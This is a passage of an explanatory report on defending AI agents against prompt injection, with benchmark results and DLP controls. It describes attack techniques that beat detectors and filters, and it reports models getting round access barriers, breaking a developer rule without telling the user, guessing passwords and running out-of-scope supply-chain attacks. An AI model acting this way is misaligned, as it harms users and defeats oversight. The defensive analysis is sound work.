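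The results differ from those on AgentDojo because the attacks are different. Most benchmark injections ask the agent to do a job other than the user's, and a list of what the user's job requires will exclude most other jobs. Zhang and colleagues chose only attacks that such a list can't exclude, so their figures don't measure how Progent performs against a typical mix. But the results show that the fall from 39.9% to 1.0% applies to one class of attack, and that an attacker who knows how the agent does its work can choose another class.

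A stricter rule could fix the refund at $899.99. But the rule writer gets the amount only while the agent is working, when the order record and the buyer's claim both arrive as tool results. It would have to determine which of them has the authority to set the refund. Zhang and colleagues recommend checking this, which requires tracking where each value came from.

### Permissions that are dangerous together

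Reviewers usually approve permissions one at a time, and each may be reasonable. Microsoft warns that an agent with access to email, files, a ticketing system and a code repository can look low-risk in each system but still combine them in ways nobody approved. The identity company Okta gives the example of EchoLeak, a flaw that Microsoft patched in its 365 Copilot assistant in June 2025. Hidden instructions in an email could make Copilot collect data from a company's file stores and send it out through trusted Microsoft domains, using only permissions it already had.

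Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", advises never combining three capabilities in one agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a means of communicating with the outside (*The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, 2025). An agent with all three can leak data to anyone who can get it to read their text. People often combine them without noticing, because they connect tools from different makers and no maker sees the whole set. A single product can also provide all three. GitHub's official connector for agents could read public problem reports, open private code and publish proposed changes.

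Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea from leaks to harmful actions. Within one session, an agent should be able to do at most two of three things: process untrustworthy inputs, access sensitive systems or private data, and change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three must not work autonomously and requires human approval or another reliable check on its actions.

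The office assistant has all three. The employee could remove any one of them, but each choice costs her something.

| Property removed | What the assistant can still do | What the employee loses |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy inputs | Open company files and write to anyone | Help with mail from anyone she hasn't approved in advance |
| Private data | Read any email and reply to it | Any answer that depends on company records, including the payment date |
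| Outside communication and changes | Read any email, open company files and prepare a draft | Automatic replies, since she must send each one herself |

Meta also describes an intermediate option for the last row, which lets the assistant write to trusted recipients without asking. But the supplier who planted the hidden line may well be one of them. The approved senders in the first row pose the same problem, because an attacker can take over a supplier's account.

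Willison's test rules out the assistant in its useful form, while Meta's allows it under supervision. Meta concedes that some popular uses fit its test badly, such as a background process that nobody is watching. An agent may also switch from one pair of properties to another during a session. For example, it could lose its outside connection before it opens internal systems, which is a simple way of withdrawing permissions after it has read untrusted text.

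Willison, in *New prompt injection papers* (2025), welcomed Meta's Rule of Two because the trifecta had covered only data theft, but then added that Meta's diagram wrongly marks the combination of untrustworthy inputs and the power to change things as safe. If an agent reads strangers' comments and can post on a company's website, a comment could make it publish a false recall notice even though it has no secrets to leak. Adding an exception for that combination would spoil the rule's simplicity. Meta says the rule supplements least privilege rather than replacing it.

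Both tests also assume that the designer has found every sink. Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* include a case from May 2026 in which Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could send email without approval, but only to the user's own inbox. When the user opened such a message, it could load images from an outside website, and those requests could carry links from which an attacker could download the user's files. A designer listing the agent's leak paths would probably have missed this one, because an email to the user's own inbox looks harmless.

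Willison thinks the outbound connection is usually the easiest of the three capabilities to give up. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which became available in June 2026, limits ChatGPT's outgoing requests. OpenAI says the mode doesn't prevent injections from appearing in what ChatGPT reads or from affecting its answers. The company's security chief, Dane Stuckey, said it was not meant for everyone because it reduces what the product can do.

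### Is the permissions problem solvable?

Companies that sell identity products argue that businesses should worry less about prompt injection and more about permissions. Oleria's *The prompt injection problem isn't solvable — but the permissions problem is* makes this case most directly: OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved, but an injection gives an agent no new powers, so a company can limit the damage by restricting what its agents may do. Okta similarly recommends giving each agent short-lived access, just before the agent needs it, for a single action or a small set of actions, and checking authorisation at every tool call. Both companies end their articles by recommending their own products.

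Despite the commercial interest, an example that Oleria takes from OpenAI supports the argument. OpenAI's testers planted a malicious email in a user's inbox. When the user asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. Drafting a reply doesn't require permission to email the chief executive, so limiting the agent's permissions to the task would have prevented this, no matter how thoroughly the email deceived the model. The Progent results on AgentDojo show the same benefit on a larger scale.

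The argument is weaker for tasks that need the dangerous permission. An agent that settles disputes must be able to issue refunds, and an assistant that sends a supplier its price agreement must be able to open price agreements and email them. Tighter limits would still help. The company could cap refunds, so that an attacker steals $175 rather than $10,000, or let the assistant open only that supplier's agreement. But an attacker can misuse some of the same actions the user needs, and the company can't block those actions without stopping the work.

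The vendors also admit that an agent's needs are hard to predict. Oleria calls setting an agent's permissions in advance "an exercise in guesswork". Okta ran 10,000 simulated attacks on different kinds of agent and concluded that restricting an agent to one system makes it "safe but useless". In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, written for the security company Sophos, McKerchar reports that pilot projects fail when companies restrict agents too tightly.

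Suppose the supplier's email says the payment should account for a credit note, which is in the contracts folder. The assistant now has a good reason to ask for access to that folder, but the hidden line in the same email also prompts it to ask for the price agreements, which it has no good reason to see. Both access requests stem from the supplier's text, and neither need appears in the employee's request. A system like Progent can detect that granting either one would expand the policy, but somebody still has to decide which to approve.

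*AgentDyn* (2026) tests defences on open-ended tasks in which such needs arise partway through, for example when the agent has to request a one-time password by email. *DRIFT* (2025), which presents a competitor to Progent, reports that every defence did poorly on this benchmark and that most blocked too much legitimate work. Several researchers worked on both DRIFT and the benchmark, so the ranking of the two systems deserves some caution. The finding that every defence struggled is more credible, since Zhang and colleagues also found that Progent blocked useful work when agents learned important values during the task.

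McKerchar proposes "sealed tools" for a company's most sensitive systems. A separate program holds the credentials and makes each request in a fixed form, and the agent can only choose a tool and fill in its parameters. This leaves an attacker few options, but the agent can't improvise and someone has to define a tool for every new use. The agent can draft the definition for a person to review. McKerchar estimates that this takes hours, which is acceptable for connecting a new system but not for answering a supplier.

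Oleria and Okta also recommend more than narrower permissions. Oleria describes two incidents at large companies in which the agents passed every identity check. In one, a chief executive's agent rewrote the company's security policy because a restriction kept it from finishing a task. Oleria concludes that companies need to monitor whether an agent's behaviour fits its purpose. Okta wants authorisation to depend on context. In its example, an agent may use the sales and payroll systems in one workflow but may not export customer data to an outside address "when the instruction came from an email attachment". That rule would have stopped the original attack on the office assistant if the hidden line had been in an attachment. But like David C's rule of thumb, it depends on a record of where the text came from.

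## Can the model itself be made to ignore injected instructions?

Okta's rule needs something to recognise an instruction and connect it with the attachment it came from. The model already reads both, so developers have tried to train it to do this itself. If the office assistant's model ignored the hidden line in the supplier's email, it would not make the harmful call, and the company wouldn't need a rule to block it.

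Models have become much better at ignoring injected instructions since late 2025. By December 2026, an attacker with 15 attempts at the best models succeeded only about 2% of the time on a leading benchmark. How useful that figure is to a company depends on who writes the attacks and how much they can practise.

### Marking, ranking, training and screening

The simplest methods change only the prompt. In Spotlighting, the harness puts markers in the context window to separate the user's request from outside data, and the developer instructs the model to give the request priority. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the employee's request after the supplier's email, so that the model reads the real task again just before it acts.

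Other methods train the model to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks the sources of its instructions. The developer's standing instructions usually come first and the user's second, while text from an email or web page has no authority of its own. The model is trained on collected or generated examples in which two sources conflict, and learns to follow the higher one. One example might contain the employee's request and an email with a planted instruction, and the correct response would answer the supplier without opening the price agreements. StruQ, a research method from 2024, reserves special markers for the data part of a prompt and trains the model to ignore any instruction there.

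Adversarial training uses harder examples. The developer finds texts that fool the current model, pairs each with the correct response and trains the model again. The attacks can come from a fixed collection or from an attacker that keeps searching for new ones while the model learns, and the choice matters a great deal.

A separate classifier, usually a much smaller model than the agent's, can read the email first and estimate how likely it is to contain an injection. The agent's own model stays unchanged. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the harness withholds the email or stops the run. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more legitimate mail, such as a supplier's request to send future invoices to a new address. A classifier can also screen what the agent produces.

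Data Sentinel is a detector that relies on a secret key. It gives a model the suspect text along with an order to repeat the key and ignore everything else. If the model fails to repeat the key, Data Sentinel flags the text as having redirected it. MELON, another detector, runs the agent twice, the second time replacing the user's task with a request to summarise the tool results. If the same tool call appears in both runs, the user's task can't be the only cause, so MELON treats the call as the result of an injection.

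### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

The twelve broken defences that Narisetty and colleagues cite come from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere. The researchers attacked examples of every method above. In most of their attacks, a program proposes texts, tries them on the defended model, scores the results and uses the best ones to propose the next batch. In one version a language model rewrites the most promising texts, and in another the attacking model learns from each score. The researchers also held an online contest in which more than 500 people looked for attacks by hand.

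The fixed attacks in AgentDojo succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, but the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. One successful text presented the attacker's steps as an access check that the agent had to complete before starting the user's task. Repeating the task doesn't prevent this attack, because the injected text is consistent with the task and adds a false condition to it.

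The trained models did no better. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, but the search succeeded 96% of the time. The attack on StruQ worked in every case the researchers tried, often by placing text that imitated a system prompt inside the data.

Classifiers failed instead because injected instructions can look legitimate. Adaptive attacks got past three of the four classifiers more than 90% of the time and past PIGuard, the most resistant, 71% of the time. One successful attack used a note claiming that a new company policy required staff to delete a tracking file whenever they rescheduled a meeting. Out of context, the note reads like an ordinary office notice, so a classifier strict enough to block it would block real notices too.

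Keeping MELON's design secret gave it only partial protection. The search succeeded 76% of the time without any knowledge of the defence, and 95% once the attacker knew how MELON worked. The stronger attack included a note telling any system that was only summarising the file to ignore the planted instructions. The harmful call then appeared only in the run with the user's real task, so MELON had no matching call to compare it with.

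Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers generous conditions, with unlimited computing power and access to each classifier's confidence score, which a stranger emailing a purchasing department would not have. Two of the twelve defences mainly target jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden material from the model themselves. The researchers also tested different defences on different models and benchmarks, so the percentages can't be used to rank them. Security researchers usually assume a well-informed attacker, which is right for deciding whether a defence offers a guarantee but less useful for estimating how often a company will suffer a successful attack. Nasr and colleagues still recommend classifiers for stopping unsophisticated attempts, which make up most of those that both Google and Khodayari and colleagues found on the public web.

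They also use a comparison with image recognition to explain why the trained models failed. Researchers in that field had trained models against fixed sets of doctored pictures, and new attacks soon defeated those models. Adversarial training gave meaningful protection only when the training loop included a search for new attacks, and only against the kinds of attack that the search covered.

### GPT-Red: an attacker that learns alongside the defender

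OpenAI has since applied this idea to language models on a large scale. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company used reinforcement learning, which trains a model through rewards, to search for attacks on its browser agent. *GPT‑Red* (July 2026) describes a much stronger attacking model, which OpenAI trained with as much computing power as it used for some of its largest post-training runs.

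GPT-Red learned through self-play, in which attacker and defender train together:

1. OpenAI sets up a simulated task and specifies which text GPT-Red controls, such as an email body, a banner on a web page, part of a local file or the output of a tool. It also specifies what counts as a successful attack.
2. GPT-Red writes an injection, observes how the defending model responds, and revises the text.
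3. GPT-Red receives a reward if the defender fails in the specified way. The defender receives a reward if it resists the attack and completes the original task.
4. Both models update, and the process repeats across many tasks and several different defenders. As the defenders improve, old attacks stop earning rewards, so GPT-Red has to find new ones.

The defender's reward depends partly on finishing the task, because a model that refused to do anything would resist every injection. OpenAI reports that the resulting robustness did not reduce its models' ordinary capabilities or make them refuse legitimate requests more often.

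After this training, OpenAI used GPT-Red to generate injections for training GPT-5.6. It does not release GPT-Red, which would be useful to attackers. On a copy of a public attack contest, GPT-Red broke an older model, GPT-5.1, in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human contestants. OpenAI also tested GPT-Red on an AI-run vending machine in its office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the real machine's agent to cut an expensive item's price to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50 too, and cancel another customer's order.

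The training clearly helped against attacks of the kind GPT-Red produces. One such attack imitates the model's own reasoning, and experiments by Ye and colleagues suggest that a model can mistake the imitation for its own reasoning. This attack worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version of GPT-5.6. Sol failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections.

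That last figure covers direct injections, which in OpenAI's usage come from a user trying to override the developer's instructions. The supplier's hidden line instead reaches the office assistant through tools and outside content, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) notes that the same model failed more often against attacks of that kind.

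OpenAI extended the approach with its next major model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the share of GPT-Red's indirect injections that the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so failures fell about 18-fold. On attacks collected by the security company Gray Swan, the success rate within 15 attempts fell about threefold, from 27.0% to 8.5%. Gray Swan tested Astra with safeguards enabled. The two measures aren't directly comparable, since the first counts single attempts. Still, the smaller improvement on Gray Swan's attacks is what we would expect from the experience with images, because a model learns most about the attacker it trains against, and other attackers use different methods.

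### What the Gray Swan benchmark measures

The outside attacks come from a public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). The paper's co-authors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American government institutes that test AI models. Over three weeks, 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios, and Gray Swan counted 8,648 successes, or about 3%. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent take the harmful action and conceal it from the user. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

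Gray Swan turns such competitions into a benchmark by removing duplicate attacks, keeping those that worked on several models and trying them on new models. The version in use in July 2026 had 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, according to The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026). The agents write code, call tools or operate a computer through its screen, and the attackers try to steal data, destroy it, compromise the system or move money. The main score is the estimated probability that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds, averaged over the scenarios.

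In July, prompt injection attacks on Claude Opus 5 had a success rate of 0.2% with one attempt and 2.0% within 15. The rates for its predecessor, Opus 4.8, were 0.5% and 5.5%. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes Anthropic's comparison with its rivals. Meta's Muse Spark had the lowest rate among them, at 16.5% within 15 attempts, and the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol, the model trained with GPT-Red, was 20.0%.

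Older results show how quickly this has changed, although the attacks were different. The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test* reports that participants in a Gray Swan competition in spring 2025 broke all 22 models, and that indirect injections succeeded 27.1% of the time. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in November 2025, a single strong injection worked on Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases, and that the success rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with a hundred. Opus 4.5 was still more robust than its main competitors.

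On 1 December 2026, Gray Swan (2026) launched a public tracker of such results. AI companies pay Gray Swan to test their models, but it says it funds the tracker itself, controls what it publishes there and has a policy on conflicts of interest. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest rates, 2.3% and 2.5% within 15 attempts. Anthropic's models were close behind, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives a rate of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, one of the best models with downloadable weights. The rate for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, which also has downloadable weights, was 94.3%.

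A company's choice of model can therefore change its exposure by a factor of about 40. Some companies run an open model on their own machines to keep confidential documents away from outside providers, but this may make it much easier for an attacker to extract those documents through instructions injected into a supplier's email.

Scores from different months shouldn't be ranked together, because Gray Swan adds new attacks as competitors invent them. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic gives results for a larger version with 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. Opus 5 scored 4.8% within 15 attempts on that version, up from 2.0% in July. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate rose from 20.0% in July to 27.0% in OpenAI's September test. Neither rise shows that the model got worse, and Argon's 2.3% in December doesn't show that it is more vulnerable than Opus 5 was in July.

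Fable 5.1 had the lowest attack success rates on the larger version, 0.1% for one attempt and 1.0% for 15. Safety classifiers passed 23% of the runs to the older Opus 4.8, so these figures describe a product rather than a single model. They are also based on only five successful attacks in 7,124 runs.

### From one attempt to fifteen, and to ten thousand

If attempts succeeded independently, each with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For Opus 5 in July, p was 0.002, so 15 attempts should have given 1 − 0.998¹⁵, or 3.0%, but the measured figure was 2.0%. Rounding doesn't fully explain the difference, because even 0.15%, the lowest rate that rounds to 0.2%, would give 2.2%.

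The attempts therefore did not behave like independent draws with a common success rate, most likely because some scenarios are much weaker than others. If all of Opus 5's weakness lay in one of the 28 scenarios, an attempt there would have to succeed 5.6% of the time to produce the 0.2% average. At least one of 15 attempts in that scenario would then succeed 58% of the time, and the average over all 28 scenarios would be 2.1%, close to the measured figure. The true pattern is probably less extreme, but Fable 5.1's results also suggest that weakness is uneven. Its attack success rate within 15 attempts was 4.1% when it operated a computer through the screen, 0.3% when it wrote code and 0.0% when it only called tools.

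So an attacker may usually succeed on one task even when the average is 2.0%. Companies don't know in advance whether their use resembles the weak scenario, and an attacker who finds that scenario has no reason to try the others.

Anthropic points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes and reach every agent that summarises it. At a success rate of 0.2% per attempt, 10,000 attempts would produce about 20 successes on average. The actual number could be very different, because identical emails to agents running the same model are not independent attempts. One wording might fail almost everywhere, while another might work in hundreds of inboxes. The attacker can find the better wording by testing on a private account first, much as GPT-Red practised on a simulated vending machine.

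### One model, four tests

The Gray Swan benchmark reuses attacks that people wrote against other models. Anthropic reports results only for models that were not targets in the competitions, because attackers tailor their texts to the model they are attacking, and a targeted model would look worse by comparison. This makes the comparison between models fairer, but the benchmark doesn't test a model against an attacker who is working on that model. Several other tests of Opus 5 come closer to this.

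| Test of Claude Opus 5 | Where the attacks came from | Attempts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark, July 2026 | Competitions, aimed at other models | 15 | 2.0% |
| Gray Swan benchmark, larger version | The same, with newer attacks | 15 | 4.8% |
| FrontierBreach | A security firm's research, adapted to office tasks | 5 | 10.0% |
| Shade, coding tasks | A program trained on the same tasks against earlier Claude models | 200 | 27 of 40 tasks |

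PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* is the closest of these to the office assistant's work. It uses long professional assignments, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy, and plants attacks modelled on ones PromptArmor's researchers have discovered. Gemini 4 Carbon did best at 2.4%, followed by Gemini 4 Argon at 4.3%, GPT-6 Astra at 7.6%, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5 at 10.0% each. Kimi K3.1 Pro was at 50.0%. The margins of error are wide, at 2.9 percentage points for Argon and 4.2 for Fable 5.2, so the order of neighbouring models is uncertain.

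PromptArmor sells security services and advertises the benchmark's high success rates as one of its strengths, so it has a reason to choose attacks that work. But a real attacker would choose them too. The broad pattern also matches Gray Swan's, with the Gemini 4 models at the top and Kimi far behind, and that agreement deserves more weight than any single percentage.

Shade, an attack program from Gray Swan, is the hardest of the four. Gray Swan trained it on 40 coding tasks against earlier Claude models, then ran it on newer models with 200 attempts per task. It succeeded at least once in 27 of the tasks against Opus 5 and in 31 against Fable 5.1, when neither had extra protection against injections. It succeeded in only 7 against Claude Sonnet 5, which did worse than Opus 5 on the July benchmark. Fable 5.1 had one of the worst scores among the Claude models against Shade, although it had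 the best score of any model against reused attacks.

Anthropic calls these conditions deliberately permissive. Outsiders usually can't practise on the exact system they mean to attack, and repeated failures may expose them. But Gray Swan did not retrain Shade on the newer models, and an attacker that adapted to them might have done better.

An attacker can also spread an attack over several messages. Cisco, which sells security products, tested 15 models with single prompts and with longer conversations, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026). GPT-5.4's failure rate rose from the low single digits to nearly 25% in the longer conversations, and Gemini 3 Pro's rose from about 18% to 73%. Amazon's Nova models, however, did better in the longer conversations. The attacker in these tests talked to the model directly, but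 a supplier who exchanges emails with the assistant for a week would have some of the same opportunities.

### Is injection nearly solved?

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* makes the optimistic case from Anthropic's results. No attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios when two safeguards outside the model were in place. The attack success rate without them was 3.7%, still far below the 31.5% Anthropic measured for Opus 4.8 on the same test. If rates keep falling at this pace, attackers may find it easier to deceive employees than to deceive their AI agents.

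The pessimistic case is that a low attack success rate measures past attacks and doesn't guarantee that the next one will fail. The NCSC doubts that the technology can ever provide such a guarantee. Nasr and colleagues argue that failing to break a defence in an evaluation can never prove that it holds. Many of the defences they broke had previously shown near-zero attack success rates.

Unlike those defences, the newer models have faced determined efforts to break them. Hundreds of competitors with prize money at stake, a trained attack program and several outside companies have attacked them, and the models still resist most attempts. That makes the 2026 figures much better evidence than the near-zero rates of 2025. But the same effort also broke 27 of 40 tasks, and attackers keep changing their methods. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, describes long, code-like passages that models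 mistake for genuine instructions.

Resistance can also decline from one release to the next. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI as saying that after seeing regressions in both models' resistance to jailbreaks, it adjusted when they refuse high-risk requests. Jailbreaks and injections are different attacks, but a company that relies on its model's resistance to either would have to retest it after every update.

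It is fair to call crude injections on public web pages a nearly solved problem, but not targeted attacks by someone who can test them beforehand. A 2% attack success rate may be acceptable when the company can easily reverse the mistake, but not when a single success could empty a bank account or publish the payroll.

Some attacks, such as the buyer's false claim in Zhang and colleagues' refund case, contain no instruction for the model to ignore. A model could refuse every instruction from an outsider and still accept a wrong amount.

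### Harmful actions that no attacker prompted

Unlike a defence aimed only at injections, training the model can also reduce its own mistakes, such as attaching the wrong spreadsheet to a reply. OpenAI tested this in simulated workplaces with email, messaging, sales and project-management software. It made the tasks deliberately difficult, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions, but every task had a safe solution. GPT-5.6 Sol caused some unintended harm in 18.8% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in 3.4%. Unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0% to 6.8%, and data leaks from 14.1% to 4.3%. These rates are higher than ordinary use would produce, but the comparison between the two models is still informative.

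OpenAI also gave the models a written policy on when to stop and ask the user for approval. The policy cut Sol's overall rate from 18.8% to 8.0%, but Astra's only from 3.4% to 3.0%. Astra's rate of data leaks was slightly higher with the policy, at 4.5%. Such a policy gives a model no reason to request approval when it has picked the wrong file without detecting the mistake.

In a related test, the models met a barrier such as an access-denied error partway through a task. Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. The overeager assistant in Biometric Update's example did the same when it tried to change the dashboard permission itself. Training had made such behaviour much rarer, but 19% is still a high rate for an agent with broad permissions.

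Anthropic found similar behaviour when it monitored its own staff's use of Opus 5, though in less than 0.01% of the outputs it checked. In one case, the developer had instructed the model not to use a certain command to fetch web pages. The model considered the rule in its reasoning, rationalised that it didn't apply, and used the command without telling the user. During a test, an early version of the model was accidentally logged out of a service and tried to get back in by guessing common passwords.

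The evidence on Astra is less consistent than OpenAI's own tests suggest. In one of those tests, OpenAI gave models extremely difficult hacking exercises and planted a shortcut that required attacking the surrounding test system. Sol made a substantial attack on the shortcut in 55.4% of cases and Astra in none. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) then found the opposite order in its own simulation, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports. In 29.2% of runs, Astra went beyond the scope of a security exercise and completed a supply chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that other people use. Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and the older GPT-5.5 in none.

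AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity, and Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. Greater skill may also explain part of the rise, since a less capable model could attempt the same attack and fail to complete it. But Astra still occasionally completed attacks after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope. It often asked for permission first and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it treated that reply as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic.

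## Can data classification and outbound filters stop a leak?

Training makes leaks rarer, but GPT-6 Astra still leaked data in 4.3% of OpenAI's deliberately difficult office tasks. A company can also put controls on the data itself. Data classification marks data by sensitivity so that rules can depend on the mark, such as a rule that keeps the most sensitive files away from the agent. Egress controls limit which outside destinations a system may contact and what it may send them. Both apply to leaks caused by an attacker and to the model's own mistakes, because neither depends on why the agent made a call.

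### Who marks the data

Suppose the office assistant's company labels its price agreements "Highly Confidential" and its payment records "Internal". The label is a short piece of information attached to the file. The file's author can choose the label, an administrator can set one for a whole folder, or software can assign one after scanning the text. The software searches for patterns such as credit card and passport numbers. A company can add its own patterns, such as the format of its contract numbers.

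A label has no effect until a rule refers to it. These rules belong to data loss prevention (DLP) software, which looks for sensitive data and blocks certain uses of it. Bertram (2026), in *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP*, warns administrators that a file can be labelled "Highly Confidential" even though no rule for Microsoft's Copilot assistant mentions that label. Bertram's test is to ask Copilot the same question before and after switching the rule on and compare the answers.

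### Filtering before and after the model

An agent that answers questions from company files usually searches an index first, and the harness copies the best matches into the context window. Some companies let the agent search everything and rely on the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, to tell the model what each user may see. A user or an attacker can talk the model out of such an instruction. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control* reports that Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon Web Services and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, advised against relying on the prompt for this in September 2026. They want the search to use the user's permissions, under the company's existing role-based or attribute-based rules, so that forbidden records never reach the context window.

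This is an identity-based control applied to each record. It matters a great deal for a support agent that serves thousands of customers, because no wording can make the model reveal a record it never received. It doesn't protect the price agreements from the office assistant, because the assistant searches with the employee's permissions.

A label rule can be stricter than the user's own rights. Microsoft lets administrators exclude files and emails with chosen labels from Copilot's answers, even when the user can open them. If the office assistant had such a rule for "Highly Confidential" files, the hidden line in the supplier's email would fail, because the assistant might find the price agreements but would receive none of their text. No access check in the earlier example could withhold that text.

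The rule also stops the assistant from helping with legitimate requests. When the supplier asks for a copy of its own current agreement, the employee has to find and send it herself. The rule can't allow the assistant to summarise an agreement for her but forbid it to send one to a stranger, because it takes effect before the assistant does either.

An output filter avoids that problem by acting only when data is about to leave. Rittenhouse and Johnson recommend output filters that detect and redact personal information. Microsoft has a related check on the text a user types into Copilot. If the text contains a chosen type of sensitive information, such as a passport number, Copilot can refuse to answer or answer without searching the web, which keeps the number from an outside search provider.

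The model has usually turned the original file into new sentences by the time text reaches an output filter, and the file's label doesn't automatically pass to them. Some systems carry labels through all of the agent's work, but an ordinary output filter has to recognise sensitive data from the words alone.

### What labels and patterns miss

DLP rules that depend on labels can't catch unlabelled sensitive data, as IDM's *Copilot Gets Sensitive Data Guardrails in Purview* points out. According to Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026), Microsoft plans to add a control in January 2027 for Copilot Cowork, its agent for office tasks, that would exclude unlabelled files and emails Microsoft's software has already classified as sensitive. It will still miss whatever the software didn't recognise. Wrong labels cause the same problem. If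 someone labels a price agreement "Internal", the rule treats it like a payment record.

Even correct labels protect data only where the software checks them. Microsoft lists several exceptions to its rule for Copilot, including calendar invitations and emails sent before 2025. DLP also doesn't scan files that a user uploads with a prompt, and policy changes may not take effect for up to four hours. Excluded files can still appear in the citations under an answer, where a file name such as "Plant closure, March" could itself reveal sensitive information. The rule originally covered only files in the company's cloud storage, but in 2026 Microsoft announced an extension to labelled Word, Excel and PowerPoint files anywhere, including on local devices, according to itelio's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* (2026).

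Pattern matching works best on data with a fixed format. A filter can easily find a 16-digit card number, but it may miss the same number written in words or in another encoding. A price has no distinctive format. The assistant could tell the supplier that a rival "charges about a seventh less than you do", which reveals the rival's approximate price without quoting a figure from any file. A second language model could catch some of these paraphrases, but an attacker could try to deceive that model too.

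Harmless facts can also add up to a sensitive one. Suppose an "Internal" payment record shows that the company paid a rival $84,000 for March, and an "Internal" delivery note shows that the rival supplied 12,000 parts. Dividing one by the other gives $7 a part, the figure the "Highly Confidential" price agreement was meant to protect. The assistant can calculate this without opening the agreement, even though both files are reasonably labelled. Labelling every payment record and delivery note as highly confidential would prevent this, but the assistant could then no longer tell a supplier when to expect payment. Labels on single files therefore can't give a general answer to Booth and colleagues' question about the sensitivity of combined data.

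An attacker can do the reverse and divide a secret into harmless-looking pieces. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) tested this at eBay with an agent whose context window contained a secret. The user asked the agent to summarise a web page, and the harness automatically added the page's title and description to the context. One of these fields contained an instruction to make a web request that included the secret. In 480 runs with Qwen2.5-7B, the agent leaked data about 89% of the time. Checks on the final answer missed 95% of the successful attacks because the user received an ordinary summary. When the attack split the secret across several requests, the amount leaked in a single request fell by 73%, and simple DLP filters missed the leak.

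The 89% figure is weak evidence about the best current models, because Lan and colleagues used a small model with minimal instructions and put the secret directly in its context. But splitting the secret works against any filter that examines each request separately, even if the model is stronger. Lan and colleagues found that restricting the domains the agent could contact and checking redirects worked considerably better than defences in the prompt.

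### When Copilot ignored the label

In early 2026, Microsoft's label rule failed because of what the company called a "code issue". Customers reported on 21 January that Copilot Chat was summarising emails marked confidential, even though their companies had DLP rules against it. Microsoft said in a service advisory on 3 February that the fault let Copilot pick up labelled messages in the Sent Items and Drafts folders, according to Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026). Other folders did not appear to be affected. Microsoft was rolling out a fix by 10 February.

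Office365ITPros tested the rule after the fix arrived, using a labelled message about a fictitious project. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but couldn't disclose the contents. That is how the rule should work, although the reply still confirms that such a message exists.

Microsoft said the fault gave nobody access to information they weren't already authorised to see, according to *Microsoft Copilot Chat exposes confidential emails of users* (Shrivastava, 2026), which draws on the BBC's coverage. NHS England, whose IT support dashboard carried a notice about the fault, said that the emails remained accessible only to their authors and that no patient data had been exposed. These statements offer some reassurance about the harm, but customers had set up the rule to keep certain text away from Copilot even when the user could read it. They lost that protection, and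 the access checks could not make up for it even though they worked throughout.

The fault is easier to repair than a model's susceptibility to injection, because it affected particular folders for an identifiable reason and Microsoft could correct the code. A company can look for similar faults by placing a labelled test message in every folder, asking Copilot about each one, and repeating the test after updates. Office365ITPros remarks that Sent Items looks like an easy place to check, since confidential messages end up there.

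### The ways out

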